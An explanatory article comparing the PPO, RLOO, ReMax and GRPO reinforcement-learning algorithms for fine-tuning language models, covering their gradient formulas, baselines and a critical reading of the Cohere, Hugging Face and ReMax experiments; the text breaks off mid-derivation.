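# PPO, RLOO, ReMax and GRPO compared: what head-to-head experiments on language-model fine-tuning show

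## How PPO, RLOO, ReMax and GRPO turn a reward into a training update

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), ReMax and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) are algorithms for fine-tuning a language model by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a scorer rates them, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI researchers published PPO, the oldest of the four, in 2017 and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. It later became the standard method for training chat models on human preferences. PPO needs a second neural network, the critic, which predicts the final reward from a partly written response. RLOO, ReMax and GRPO, which researchers brought to language models in 2023 and 2024, are critic-free. They use the rewards of sampled responses instead of a critic's predictions. All four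 algorithms start from the same update formula, but published experiments rank them in contradictory orders.

### The training loop and its two uses

The policy is the model being trained. In each round of training, the policy generates one or more responses to each prompt in a batch, the scorer assigns every response a reward, and the algorithm uses the rewards to update the policy's weights. The updated policy then responds to the next batch of prompts. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his online textbook on post-training, Lambert describes runs of thousands or even millions of batches.

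The reward is normally one number for the whole response, given at the last token (a word or piece of a word). In *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, He, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove that using only this number does not distort the average update, even if some tokens deserve more credit than others, provided the number equals the sum of the tokens' unseen individual rewards.

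Researchers compare the algorithms on alignment to human preferences and on reasoning tasks with checkable answers, mostly mathematics and code. In the usual alignment pipeline, described in *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024), trainers first fine-tune the model on example responses, then train a reward model on pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one, then run reinforcement learning against the reward model's scores. A common test is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's response to a fixed comparison response. Because the reward model only approximates human preferences, the policy can drift towards text that scores well but reads badly. Trainers therefore add a KL penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting policy (the reference model). The four methods do not all apply this penalty in the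 same place. In reasoning tasks, a rule or a test supplies a verifiable reward. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward of 1 if the response contains the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. It drops the KL penalty because there is no learned reward model to exploit.

### The policy gradient

Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a policy with weights $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $R(y)$ for the reward. Training should raise the expected reward, $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(y)$. Nobody can sum over every possible response, so the gradient, meaning the direction in weight space in which $J$ rises fastest, has to come from samples. The identity $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla \log \pi$ makes that possible:

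$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over responses that the policy itself writes, so a finite batch of them gives an estimate. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. With $s_t$ for the prompt plus the tokens before position $t$, this leads to the general form:

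$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$ gives the direction in which to change the weights to make token $y_t$ more likely. $\hat A_t$ scales this change, and a negative value reverses it. Replacing $\hat A_t$ with the raw reward $R(y)$ gives REINFORCE, a 1992 algorithm that RLOO and ReMax are partly named after.

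### Why subtracting a baseline helps

Raw rewards produce noisy updates. Suppose a toy policy with a single weight answers a prompt with A half the time and B half the time. Raising the weight makes A more likely, and the log-probability gradient is $+0.5$ for A and $-0.5$ for B. If the reward is 11 for A and 9 for B, sampling A gives an update of $11 \times 0.5 = 5.5$ and sampling B gives $9 \times (-0.5) = -4.5$. The average update is $0.5$, which correctly favours A, but half of the individual updates point the wrong way. Subtracting 10 from both rewards changes the updates to $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$ for A and $(-1) \times (-0.5) = 0.5$ for B, which removes the noise and leaves the average unchanged.

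The 10 is a baseline, the expected reward that an algorithm subtracts from the actual reward. What remains is the advantage: how much better a response or token did than the baseline predicted. The average survives the subtraction because probabilities add up to 1. For any number $b$ that does not depend on which response came out,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

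The baseline $b$ may depend on the prompt. In the token-by-token version, it may also depend on earlier tokens, but not on the token whose probability it weights. A poor choice of $b$ cannot bias the update, but it can leave the update noisy or even make it noisier.

Bias and variance are the two ways in which an estimated gradient can go wrong, and the argument over the critic is largely about trading one for the other. Let $g$ be the true gradient and $\hat g_B$ an estimate from a batch of $B$ responses. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, use the standard decomposition

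$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat g_B - g \rVert^2 = \lVert \text{bias} \rVert^2 + \frac{V}{B},$$

where $V$ measures the variance. A larger batch shrinks the variance term and does nothing to the bias. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, regard bias as the worse fault for this reason: even with unlimited samples, it can make training settle on a poor solution or fail to converge.

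### PPO: a critic, GAE and a clipped ratio

PPO takes its baseline from the critic, written $V(s_t)$, which outputs a forecast of the final reward at every token position. Training fits the critic to observed rewards by squared error while the policy itself is changing. With forecasts available at each position, PPO can ask how much a single token changed the outlook. Leaving out discounting of later rewards, as most language-model work does, the one-step residual is

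$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is zero before the last token (KL penalty aside) and $V$ is zero after it. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the formula from the 2015 paper by Schulman and colleagues, adds up the residuals from token $t$ onwards with shrinking weights:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

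To see what $\lambda$ does, suppose a three-token response earns a reward of 1, and the critic predicts 0.25 after the prompt, 0.25 after the first token, and 0.75 after the second.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast before the token | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Residual $\delta_t$ | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Advantage, $\lambda = 0$ | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Advantage, $\lambda = 0.95$ | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
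| Advantage, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

At $\lambda = 0$ each token's advantage is the change in the critic's prediction, so the second token gets most of the credit. This is bootstrapping, which uses the critic's prediction, 0.75, in place of a reward that has not yet arrived. An accurate prediction locates the decisive token with very little noise. But if the prediction is wrong and the second token made no difference, the policy learns to favour an irrelevant token, and more samples will not help until the critic improves. At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage becomes $R - V(s_t)$. The critic is then only a baseline, so its errors add variance but no bias, and the estimate includes all the randomness of the finished response.

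Values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 mix the final reward with the critic's forecasts, in proportions that depend on length. The final reward enters a token's advantage with weight $\lambda$ raised to the number of tokens still to come. *Lecture 3* of the course that accompanies Lambert's book gives 0.95 as a typical setting for language models. With 99 tokens to come, the reward's weight is $0.95^{99}$, or about 0.006, and the critic's forecasts make up the rest. With 999 to come, the weight is around $10^{-22}$. A setting that balances bias and variance over a few dozen steps therefore relies almost entirely on the critic at the start of a long chain of reasoning.

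PPO's other component limits the size of the update. Generating responses is expensive, so PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch (Lambert gives two to four as typical), and after the first step the responses come from a slightly outdated policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. PPO corrects for this with the probability ratio $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)$ and maximises

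$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\big].$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with positive advantage stops receiving updates once its probability has risen by more than 20% since the policy sampled it, and a token with negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by more than 20%. Taking the minimum makes the limit one-sided, so a token whose probability has moved the wrong way still receives the gradient that would correct it. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was −0.39 without clipping and 0.82 with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Those policies were very different from a pretrained language model, since they were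 networks with two layers of 64 units, trained from a random start.

### RLOO and ReMax: baselines from extra responses

RLOO samples $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares each with the others:

$$\hat A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j.$$

The average reward of the other responses estimates how well the policy does on this prompt, so a hard prompt gets a low baseline. This average leaves out the response's own reward, so it exactly meets the condition for an unbiased baseline. Ahmadian and colleagues treat the whole response as one action because only complete responses receive a true reward. Every token in response $i$ therefore gets the same $\hat A_i$, and the method doesn't estimate which tokens mattered. RLOO in this form has no critic, no $\lambda$ and no clipping.

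ReMax gets its baseline from a single additional response. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, gives the formula as

$$\hat A = R(y) - R(\bar y),$$

where $y$ is a sampled response and $\bar y$ is the greedy response, which the policy produces by choosing its most probable token at every step. The greedy response does not depend on the random draw of $y$, so this baseline is unbiased too, and the method works with one sampled response per prompt. In exchange, the policy has to generate, and the scorer has to rate, a response that serves only for comparison. The greedy reward can also sit far from the average. If the policy solves a problem one time in four, the ideal baseline is about 0.25, whereas a pass-or-fail reward makes the greedy baseline either 0 or 1.

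### GRPO and Dr. GRPO

GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It objects to the critic's size and doubts that a critic can learn accurate forecasts at every token when only the last one receives a score. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio and replaces the critic with statistics of the group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R},$$

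where $\bar R$ is the mean reward of the $G$ responses to the prompt and $\sigma_R$ their standard deviation. As in RLOO, all tokens of a response share one advantage. The original experiment sampled 64 responses per question and made a single policy update per batch. At the first update every ratio equals 1, so in that experiment the clipping should have had nothing to clip.

Liu and colleagues object to the division by $\sigma_R$, and their variant, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), removes it:

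$$\hat A_i = R_i - \bar R.$$

At first sight this breaks the rule for baselines, since $\bar R$ includes the response's own reward. Separating that reward out shows that no harm follows:

$$R_i - \bar R = \frac{G-1}{G}R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j = \frac{G-1}{G}\Big(R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j\Big).$$

The bracketed term is RLOO's advantage, so Dr. GRPO's advantage is RLOO's multiplied by $(G-1)/G$, which is 0.75 for four responses and 0.98 for 64. This factor is the same for every prompt, so a slightly higher learning rate cancels it, and common optimizers are largely unaffected by the overall scale of the gradient. Any real gap between RLOO and GRPO in an experiment must therefore come from the standard deviation, the clipping, the KL penalty or the averaging over tokens.

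Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts. For pass-or-fail rewards and a success rate $p$, the standard deviation in a large group approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$. Dividing by it multiplies a prompt's influence by 2 at a 50% success rate, by 3.3 at 10% and by 10 at 1%. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that in the large-group limit GRPO maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over prompts, while Dr. GRPO maximizes the average of $p$. Both objectives are highest when the policy solves every prompt, but they weight prompts differently during training. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the extra weight on the hardest and easiest prompts hurts.

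GRPO's original objective also divides each response's contribution by its length in tokens, and Dr. GRPO removes this division as well. The division gives a long wrong answer a weaker penalty per token than a short one, which favours longer wrong answers. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on competition mathematics with both versions. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made incorrect responses much shorter. They also found the same division in all five open-source PPO implementations they inspected, although PPO's published objective doesn't include it. The PPO runs in a comparison may therefore have the same length bias as GRPO.

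### One prompt, four responses

Suppose the policy writes four responses to a mathematics problem and only one is correct, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0.

| Method | Baseline | Advantage, correct response | Advantage, each wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 0 for the correct one, 1/3 for the others | 1 | −1/3 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO | 0.25, then division by 0.433 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
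| ReMax, greedy response fails | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ReMax, greedy response succeeds | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| PPO with $\lambda = 1$, first token, critic forecasts 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |

RLOO, Dr. GRPO and GRPO all give the correct response a positive advantage three times the size of each wrong response's negative one, so for this prompt they differ only in scale. The GRPO figures use a standard deviation computed with $G$ in the denominator. Code that uses $G-1$ gets a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.433, which makes the advantages 1.5 and −0.5. ReMax learns from only the correct response or only the wrong ones, depending on whether its greedy response is correct. PPO matches Dr. GRPO here only because the critic's forecast equals the group's average reward. A forecast of 0.6 would give advantages of 0.4 and −0.6, and the gradient estimate would still be unbiased at $\lambda = 1$.

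If all four responses are correct, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the average of the rest, so RLOO and GRPO assign each response an advantage of zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. This happens often when rewards are pass or fail. A prompt that the policy solves nine times in ten produces a uniform group of four about 66% of the time, and a uniform group of sixteen about 19% of the time. PPO can still learn from such a group. If its value model predicts a reward of 0.9, four correct responses each get a small positive advantage at the first token. ReMax also gets a signal whenever a sampled response's reward differs from the greedy response's reward.

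Scores from a learned reward model rarely tie exactly, but GRPO can exaggerate small differences between them. Rewards of 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 2.00 yield the same GRPO advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This magnifies the 0.01 difference even if it is only noise in the reward model. Wei and colleagues warn that with continuous rewards the division can give too much weight to groups that provide little useful training signal, and they preferred Dr. GRPO in their robot-control experiments.

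DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, discards groups whose responses are all correct or all incorrect. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which trains with DAPO, does this so that relative advantages are meaningful. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) points out that this filter biases the baseline. On a prompt with a true success rate of 10%, the groups of four that survive the filter have an average success rate of about 29%, so the baseline is too high and correct responses get too little credit. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales this error but does not remove it. The damage is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because a discarded group would have added zero to the update. For any single prompt, the average update therefore keeps its direction, and the filter changes how much weight each prompt gets relative to others.

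## The 2024 RLOO study on summarisation and dialogue

In the 2024 paper *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian and colleagues at the AI company Cohere argued that PPO is poorly suited to training chat models on human preferences and that REINFORCE, a far simpler method, produces better models with less computation. RLOO is the version of REINFORCE that did best in their experiments.

The experiments covered two tasks. The first was summarising Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, which has about 116,000 posts with human-written summaries and 93,000 pairs of summaries in which people marked the better one. The second was replying to a user in conversations from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH), which has 112,000 pairs of chatbot replies. The team trained Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on both tasks and Llama-7B on HH only. They trained one reward model for each of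 these three pairings of model and dataset and used it for every algorithm, so the algorithms' rewards are directly comparable within each pairing.

They then measured win rates on 1,000 test prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 compared each model's response with the dataset's reference summary for TL;DR and with the reply that people had preferred for HH. For each algorithm, they tested the checkpoint with the highest reward on test prompts. The table gives win rates in per cent for each number of responses per prompt, $G$.

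| Method | $G$ | TL;DR (Pythia) | HH (Pythia) | HH (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO | 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 1 | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 1 | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 1 | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

### What changes between PPO and RLOO

RLOO with four responses beats PPO by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 points. Several things differ between the two algorithms, and the rows in between help to separate them. Vanilla policy gradient is PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and without the clipped ratio. It still trains a critic, but uses it only as a baseline. The REINFORCE run has no critic. Its baseline is the average of all rewards so far in training, which is the same number for every prompt, and it treats the whole response as a single action. RLOO replaces that average with the rewards of other responses to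 the same prompt. Subtracting neighbouring rows gives the contribution of each change, in percentage points:

| Change | TL;DR (Pythia) | HH (Pythia) | HH (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set $\lambda = 1$ and drop the clipped ratio | +2.8 | +7.2 | +20.3 |
| Replace the critic with a moving average, and treat the response as one action | +0.3 | +1.5 | +3.0 |
| Sample two responses per prompt and use RLOO's baseline | +3.5 | +9.7 | +6.9 |
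| Sample four responses instead of two | +3.7 | −3.9 | +1.9 |
| Total, PPO to RLOO with $G = 4$ | +10.3 | +14.5 | +32.1 |

The source of RLOO's lead over PPO differs by task. On TL;DR, 7.2 of the 10.3 points appear only when the algorithm samples more than one response per prompt, which PPO did not do in this study. On HH with Llama, 20.3 of the 32.1 points come from replacing PPO with vanilla policy gradient, which does not use RLOO's baseline.

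Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. With 1,000 test prompts, the difference between two win rates near 70% has a standard error of about 2 points, so vanilla policy gradient's 2.8-point lead over PPO on TL;DR is weak evidence by itself. (Ahmadian and colleagues report a lead of 3.2 to 20.3 points across their tests, but the lower end calculated from their win rates is 2.8.) On HH with Pythia, RLOO scored 3.9 points lower with four responses per prompt than with two, which is another reason to be cautious about gaps of this size.

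The second row of changes bears on one of the study's main claims, that an algorithm for this task has no need to model partial responses. At $\lambda = 1$ the mathematics already implies most of this. All the algorithms in the study subtract the KL penalty from the reward. Write $r$ for the reward model's score and $\kappa_i = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y_i \mid s_i)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid s_i)\big)$ for token $i$'s share of the penalty. The whole-response update weights the gradient of every token by

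$$r - \beta \sum_{i} \kappa_i - b,$$

where $b$ is the moving average. Vanilla policy gradient counts only the penalties from token $t$ onwards and subtracts the critic's forecast:

$$r - \beta \sum_{i \ge t} \kappa_i - V(s_t).$$

The two expressions differ only in the penalties on earlier tokens and the baseline. Neither the penalties nor the baseline depends on which token is sampled at position $t$, so the two methods follow the same gradient on average and differ only in noise. In the experiment, a running-average baseline, which takes almost no computation, worked at least as well as one from a second neural network.

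### The λ and clipping ablations

To explain PPO's low scores, Ahmadian and colleagues varied its settings one at a time on HH with Llama. They trained with $\lambda$ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward during training was highest at $\lambda = 1$ and fell with each reduction, so PPO did worse the more it relied on the critic's forecasts.

They then kept $\lambda$ at 1 and removed clipping, first alone and then together with the probability ratio. Neither change hurt performance, and removing clipping may have helped slightly. Across all three pairings, clipping had affected less than 5% of the loss on average. This is to be expected, since they took two gradient steps on each batch and clipping could only affect the second.

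Ahmadian and colleagues explain their results by comparing language-model fine-tuning with the problems PPO was designed for. A robot controller usually starts from random weights, its gradient estimates vary widely, and one bad update can ruin it, so it can make sense to accept some bias from a critic in exchange for less variance. A language model starts from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, which leave only a few continuations likely. After the first token of a reply, the Llama model's most probable next token held about 60% of the probability on average, and the top 16 held over 90%, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. Ahmadian and colleagues infer that gradient estimates vary less in this setting and that destructive updates are unlikely, so there is little benefit in accepting the critic's bias. They also note that earlier reports of REINFORCE failing at text generation involved models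 with random or weak starting weights.

The evidence for this argument is indirect, because the study did not measure the variance of the gradient. A policy that is predictable at each token can still be unpredictable over a whole reply. If the top token has a 60% chance at every step, the chance that a 60-token reply consists only of top tokens is about $5 \times 10^{-14}$. The Llama runs also used batches of 2,048, which are large enough to greatly reduce variance under any policy.

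An inaccurate critic could also explain the $\lambda$ ablation. At $\lambda = 0$ the update depends entirely on the critic, so critic errors would produce the same ordering even if variance were high. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a measure of the critic's accuracy, which Ahmadian and colleagues do not report. They also do not report how they initialised the critic.

RLOO's results suggest that variance still matters. RLOO and REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline both give unbiased estimates of the same gradient, so RLOO's lead must come from less noisy updates, through a better baseline and more samples. With Llama and four responses per prompt, that lead is 7.2 points on TL;DR and 8.8 on HH. A more defensible argument is that variance is worth reducing, but that in these runs extra responses were a better way to reduce it than the critic's value estimates.

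### The PPO run with 16.5-token replies

Reply length may explain part of the 32.1-point gap on HH with Llama. PPO's replies averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 39.1 for vanilla policy gradient, 47.2 for REINFORCE and 60.6 for RLOO with four responses. When a sample prompt asked why it hurts to stretch too hard, the PPO model replied only, "Stretching too hard can cause muscle soreness or injury." The RLOO model opened with the same sentence, then explained the cause and advised stretching gradually. The PPO reply contains no errors, but GPT-4 was instructed to pick the more helpful reply for this dataset, and a single sentence will usually lose to a fuller answer.

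This looks much more like a failed run than a limit of the algorithm. The other algorithms earned higher rewards from the same reward model with longer replies, so PPO's short replies did not come from a reward model that favoured brevity. PPO failed to optimise its own objective. Its win rate is also far from those of the other methods on this pairing, which all scored between 52.3% and 64.1%. These include two methods that avoid reinforcement learning: direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on the preference pairs, and RAFT, which samples several responses and fine-tunes the model on the best one. On TL;DR, by contrast, PPO finished a point ahead of DPO, and its sample summary reads much like the others.

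The failure also appears to depend on one setting, $\lambda$. Vanilla policy gradient, which scored 52.3%, is PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and no clipped ratio, and removing the ratio made no meaningful difference in the ablation. PPO with $\lambda = 1$ should therefore also have scored in the low fifties. Since $\lambda = 1$ is a legitimate PPO setting, most of the gap is between two configurations of the same algorithm. Ahmadian and colleagues do not report which $\lambda$ they used for the PPO run in the win-rate table.

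A $\lambda$ below 1 combined with a poorly trained critic could explain the short replies. If the critic predicts zero everywhere, as an untrained one might, then, ignoring the KL penalty, each token's advantage is the final reward multiplied by $\lambda$ once for each token still to come. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the token that ends the reply gets the full reward, a token with 15 more to come gets 46% of it, and a token with 60 more to come gets 5%. If rewards are positive, the update reinforces stopping more strongly than continuing, and replies shrink until the critic learns to predict the reward. This is only a conjecture about these runs, but it fits the fact that replies more than doubled in length, from 16.5 to 39.1 tokens, under vanilla policy gradient, where this effect cannot occur.

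Ahmadian and colleagues tried three learning rates for RLOO and two for PPO, but the extra option made no difference because they used $10^{-6}$, the lowest candidate, for every method. They do not say how many random seeds they used, and a single unlucky run could account for a good part of the Llama result. That result is fair evidence that PPO is easy to get wrong, but the 32.1-point gap is far too high as an estimate of how much worse a working PPO run would be.

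The study's robustness tests compared RLOO only with RAFT, so they don't show whether RLOO is more robust than PPO. Ahmadian and colleagues added random noise to the reward model's scores, with standard deviations of 1, 3 and 5. At the two higher levels, RAFT lost much more reward than RLOO. They also raised the weight of the KL penalty from 0.1 to as much as 1. Under the heavier penalties, RAFT earned less reward than RLOO and still moved further from the reference model. RAFT is vulnerable to noise because it learns only from the top-ranked response, and noise can change which response that is. PPO learns from every response it samples, so it may respond to noise differently.

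### Other PPO and RLOO runs on TL;DR

Readers can check the study's PPO and RLOO scores separately against two other projects that trained Pythia models on TL;DR. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce OpenAI's earlier summarisation work, using PPO to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and four random seeds for each size. A few months later, Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024) introduced an RLOO implementation for TRL, the company's open-source training library, and tested it with models from the PPO project. TRL's documentation, *RLOO Trainer*, still refers to *Back to Basics* when describing the method.

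Both projects used the dataset's human-written summaries as the comparison responses, as Ahmadian and colleagues did. The judges, however, were not all the same:

| Run with Pythia-6.9B on TL;DR | Judge | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, Ahmadian and colleagues | GPT-4 | 67.6% |
| RLOO with $G = 2$, Ahmadian and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74.2% |
| RLOO with $G = 4$, Ahmadian and colleagues | GPT-4 | 77.9% |
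| PPO, best model, Huang and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | nearly 80% |
| RLOO with $G = 2$, Hugging Face | GPT-4 | 78.7% |

The two PPO win rates, which are 12 points apart, aren't directly comparable, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may disagree about the same summary and the two teams gave their judges different instructions. Ahmadian and colleagues told GPT-4 that a good summary is precise and concise. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to judge accuracy, coverage and coherence, which gives a longer summary more chance to win, and PPO's win rate did rise with summary length in their results. Their figure of nearly 80% is also for their best model, which makes PPO look better than an average over seeds would.

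Comparing Huang and colleagues' PPO runs with Hugging Face's RLOO runs is more informative, because both projects used the same fine-tuned starting models and reward models. PPO reached a win rate of nearly 80% with one judge, and RLOO reached 78.7% with the other. Hugging Face describes RLOO's win rate as competitive with PPO's and claims a consistent lead only over offline methods such as DPO. RLOO probably did not show a 10-point advantage over PPO, since Hugging Face would likely have reported one in a post introducing RLOO.

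In the rerun, RLOO scored 78.7% using only two responses per prompt, which is higher than both RLOO results in the original study. The rerun is not fully independent, because Ahmadian and colleagues worked with Hugging Face on the TRL implementation, and Ahmadian contributed the code that computes the advantages.

The PPO runs of Huang and colleagues also show that $\lambda$ below 1 need not cause trouble on short texts. They used 0.95 on summaries of up to 53 tokens, so the final reward had a weight of only about 7% at the first token of the longest summaries. However, they gave their critic a good start by initialising it from the reward model, and they trained for longer, on one million responses. Ahmadian and colleagues trained PPO on about 307,000, if each of their 600 steps on TL;DR used a full batch of 512. Either difference could have raised PPO's score, and neither is evidence against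 the algorithm.

Huang and colleagues also tested reward whitening, an optional step in PPO that divides the rewards in each small batch by their standard deviation. Turning it on made PPO's summaries shorter and lowered their win rate. Among summaries of similar length, though, the win rates with and without whitening were about the same. Nothing indicates that whitening caused the 16.5-token replies on HH, but the result makes it sensible to check average length before attributing a low win rate to the algorithm.

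RLOO also has implementation problems. Hugging Face's version keeps PPO's clipped ratio but computes it for the whole response. Training used bf16, a 16-bit number format in which the probabilities recorded during generation differ slightly from those recomputed during training. For a single token, the error is usually too small to trigger clipping. Over a whole response, the errors of all the tokens are multiplied together, and the product can pass the limit even when the policy has not changed. Hugging Face found that clipping removed the gradient for about 3% of the data under PPO and for 20–40% under RLOO. Taking more gradient steps per batch barely changed the share for RLOO, which suggests that rounding caused the clipping.

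The worked example in the post exaggerates this effect. It gives a ratio of 12.19 for one response, but the calculation sums ten token log-probabilities from generation and only nine from training. With nine on both sides, the ratio is within 3% of 1. The 20–40% figure comes from actual training, so this error does not refute it. If that figure is right, RLOO reached 78.7% while learning from as little as 60% of its responses, and a version without clipping, like the one Ahmadian and colleagues describe, might do better.

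Huang and colleagues' results with their smallest PPO models show a risk in how the original study chose its checkpoints. Two of their four runs with the 1-billion-parameter model drifted very far from the reference model and began to write summaries without spaces between words. These two runs earned higher rewards than the others, even after subtracting the KL penalty, yet GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. The reward model of this size agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of summary pairs, compared with 77% for the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model.

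Ahmadian and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the highest test reward, which could select this kind of model. They acknowledge that they did not study over-optimisation of the reward model. Their larger reward models were probably more reliable, and RLOO's high win rates suggest that over-optimisation did not harm it much. Still, picking checkpoints this way can lower the win rate of an algorithm that maximises a flawed reward too well, and the final win rates alone do not show whether that happened in any of the runs.

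## The ReMax study and its greedy-response baseline

*ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) made the case for dropping PPO's critic before the Cohere study did. It argued that PPO was built for problems that language-model fine-tuning does not have. It proposed REINFORCE with one addition, a baseline equal to the reward of the policy's greedy response. In the paper's main experiment, this method did about as well as PPO.

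### Three premises about fine-tuning

Li and colleagues contrast fine-tuning with StarCraft II, a strategy game that stands for the general problems PPO was meant to solve.

A language model generates a response much faster than a game plays out, so it is practical to generate a second response purely for comparison. This speed advantage shrinks as responses get longer, and the main experiment capped them at 256 tokens.

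Transitions in text generation are deterministic because the next state is always the existing text plus the chosen token, unlike in StarCraft, where the same move can lead to different situations. REINFORCE is usually criticized because randomness in the environment makes its updates noisy, but in text generation the only randomness comes from the policy's choice of tokens. Deterministic transitions also make the greedy response the same every time, so generating it once is enough.

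The reward arrives only at the end of the response, so there are no intermediate rewards for a critic to add up. Li and colleagues therefore regard the task as close to a single-step problem.

These premises make a critic less necessary but not useless. When a policy has written half a solution, an accurate critic can estimate the chance that it will finish correctly, which a single baseline per prompt cannot do. He and colleagues conjecture on theoretical grounds that PPO has the more accurate baseline, and they predict that it may outperform ReMax, RLOO and GRPO across a broader range of applications. Whether it does depends on how accurate critics are in practice, which we can't know from theory alone.

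### From plain REINFORCE to a greedy baseline

Li and colleagues first tried REINFORCE with no baseline on the HH dialogue data. With OPT-1.3B, the gradients grew sharply and training tended to diverge. With Llama-2-7B, training did not diverge, but the model reached a lower reward than it did with ReMax.

The ReMax paper attributes plain REINFORCE's difficulties to the scale of the rewards. In one small batch for Llama-2-7B, reward-model scores ran from −14.25 to 7.25, and after a full pass through the data they still ran from −8.125 to 7.56. Suppose the policy's responses to some prompt usually score −12 and a new one scores −9. The new response is better than usual, yet plain REINFORCE makes it less likely because its reward is negative. A moving average of all rewards, as in the Cohere study's REINFORCE runs, corrects for the overall level but not for differences between prompts. ReMax's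 baseline, the reward of the greedy response, varies with the prompt and also adjusts as the policy improves.

The REINFORCE runs had no baseline, so comparing ReMax with them shows that using a baseline helped, but not that the greedy baseline beats a moving average.

### What the variance analysis proves

Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the greedy reward leaves the average update unchanged, but their proof assumes that responses are sampled from the policy's full distribution. In the main experiment, both ReMax and PPO used top-p sampling at 0.9, which excludes the least likely tokens at each step, so the baseline's effect on the average update cancels only approximately.

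Li and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the variance,

$$\mathrm{Var} \le \frac{4\,r_{\max}^2\,T^2 S^2}{N},$$

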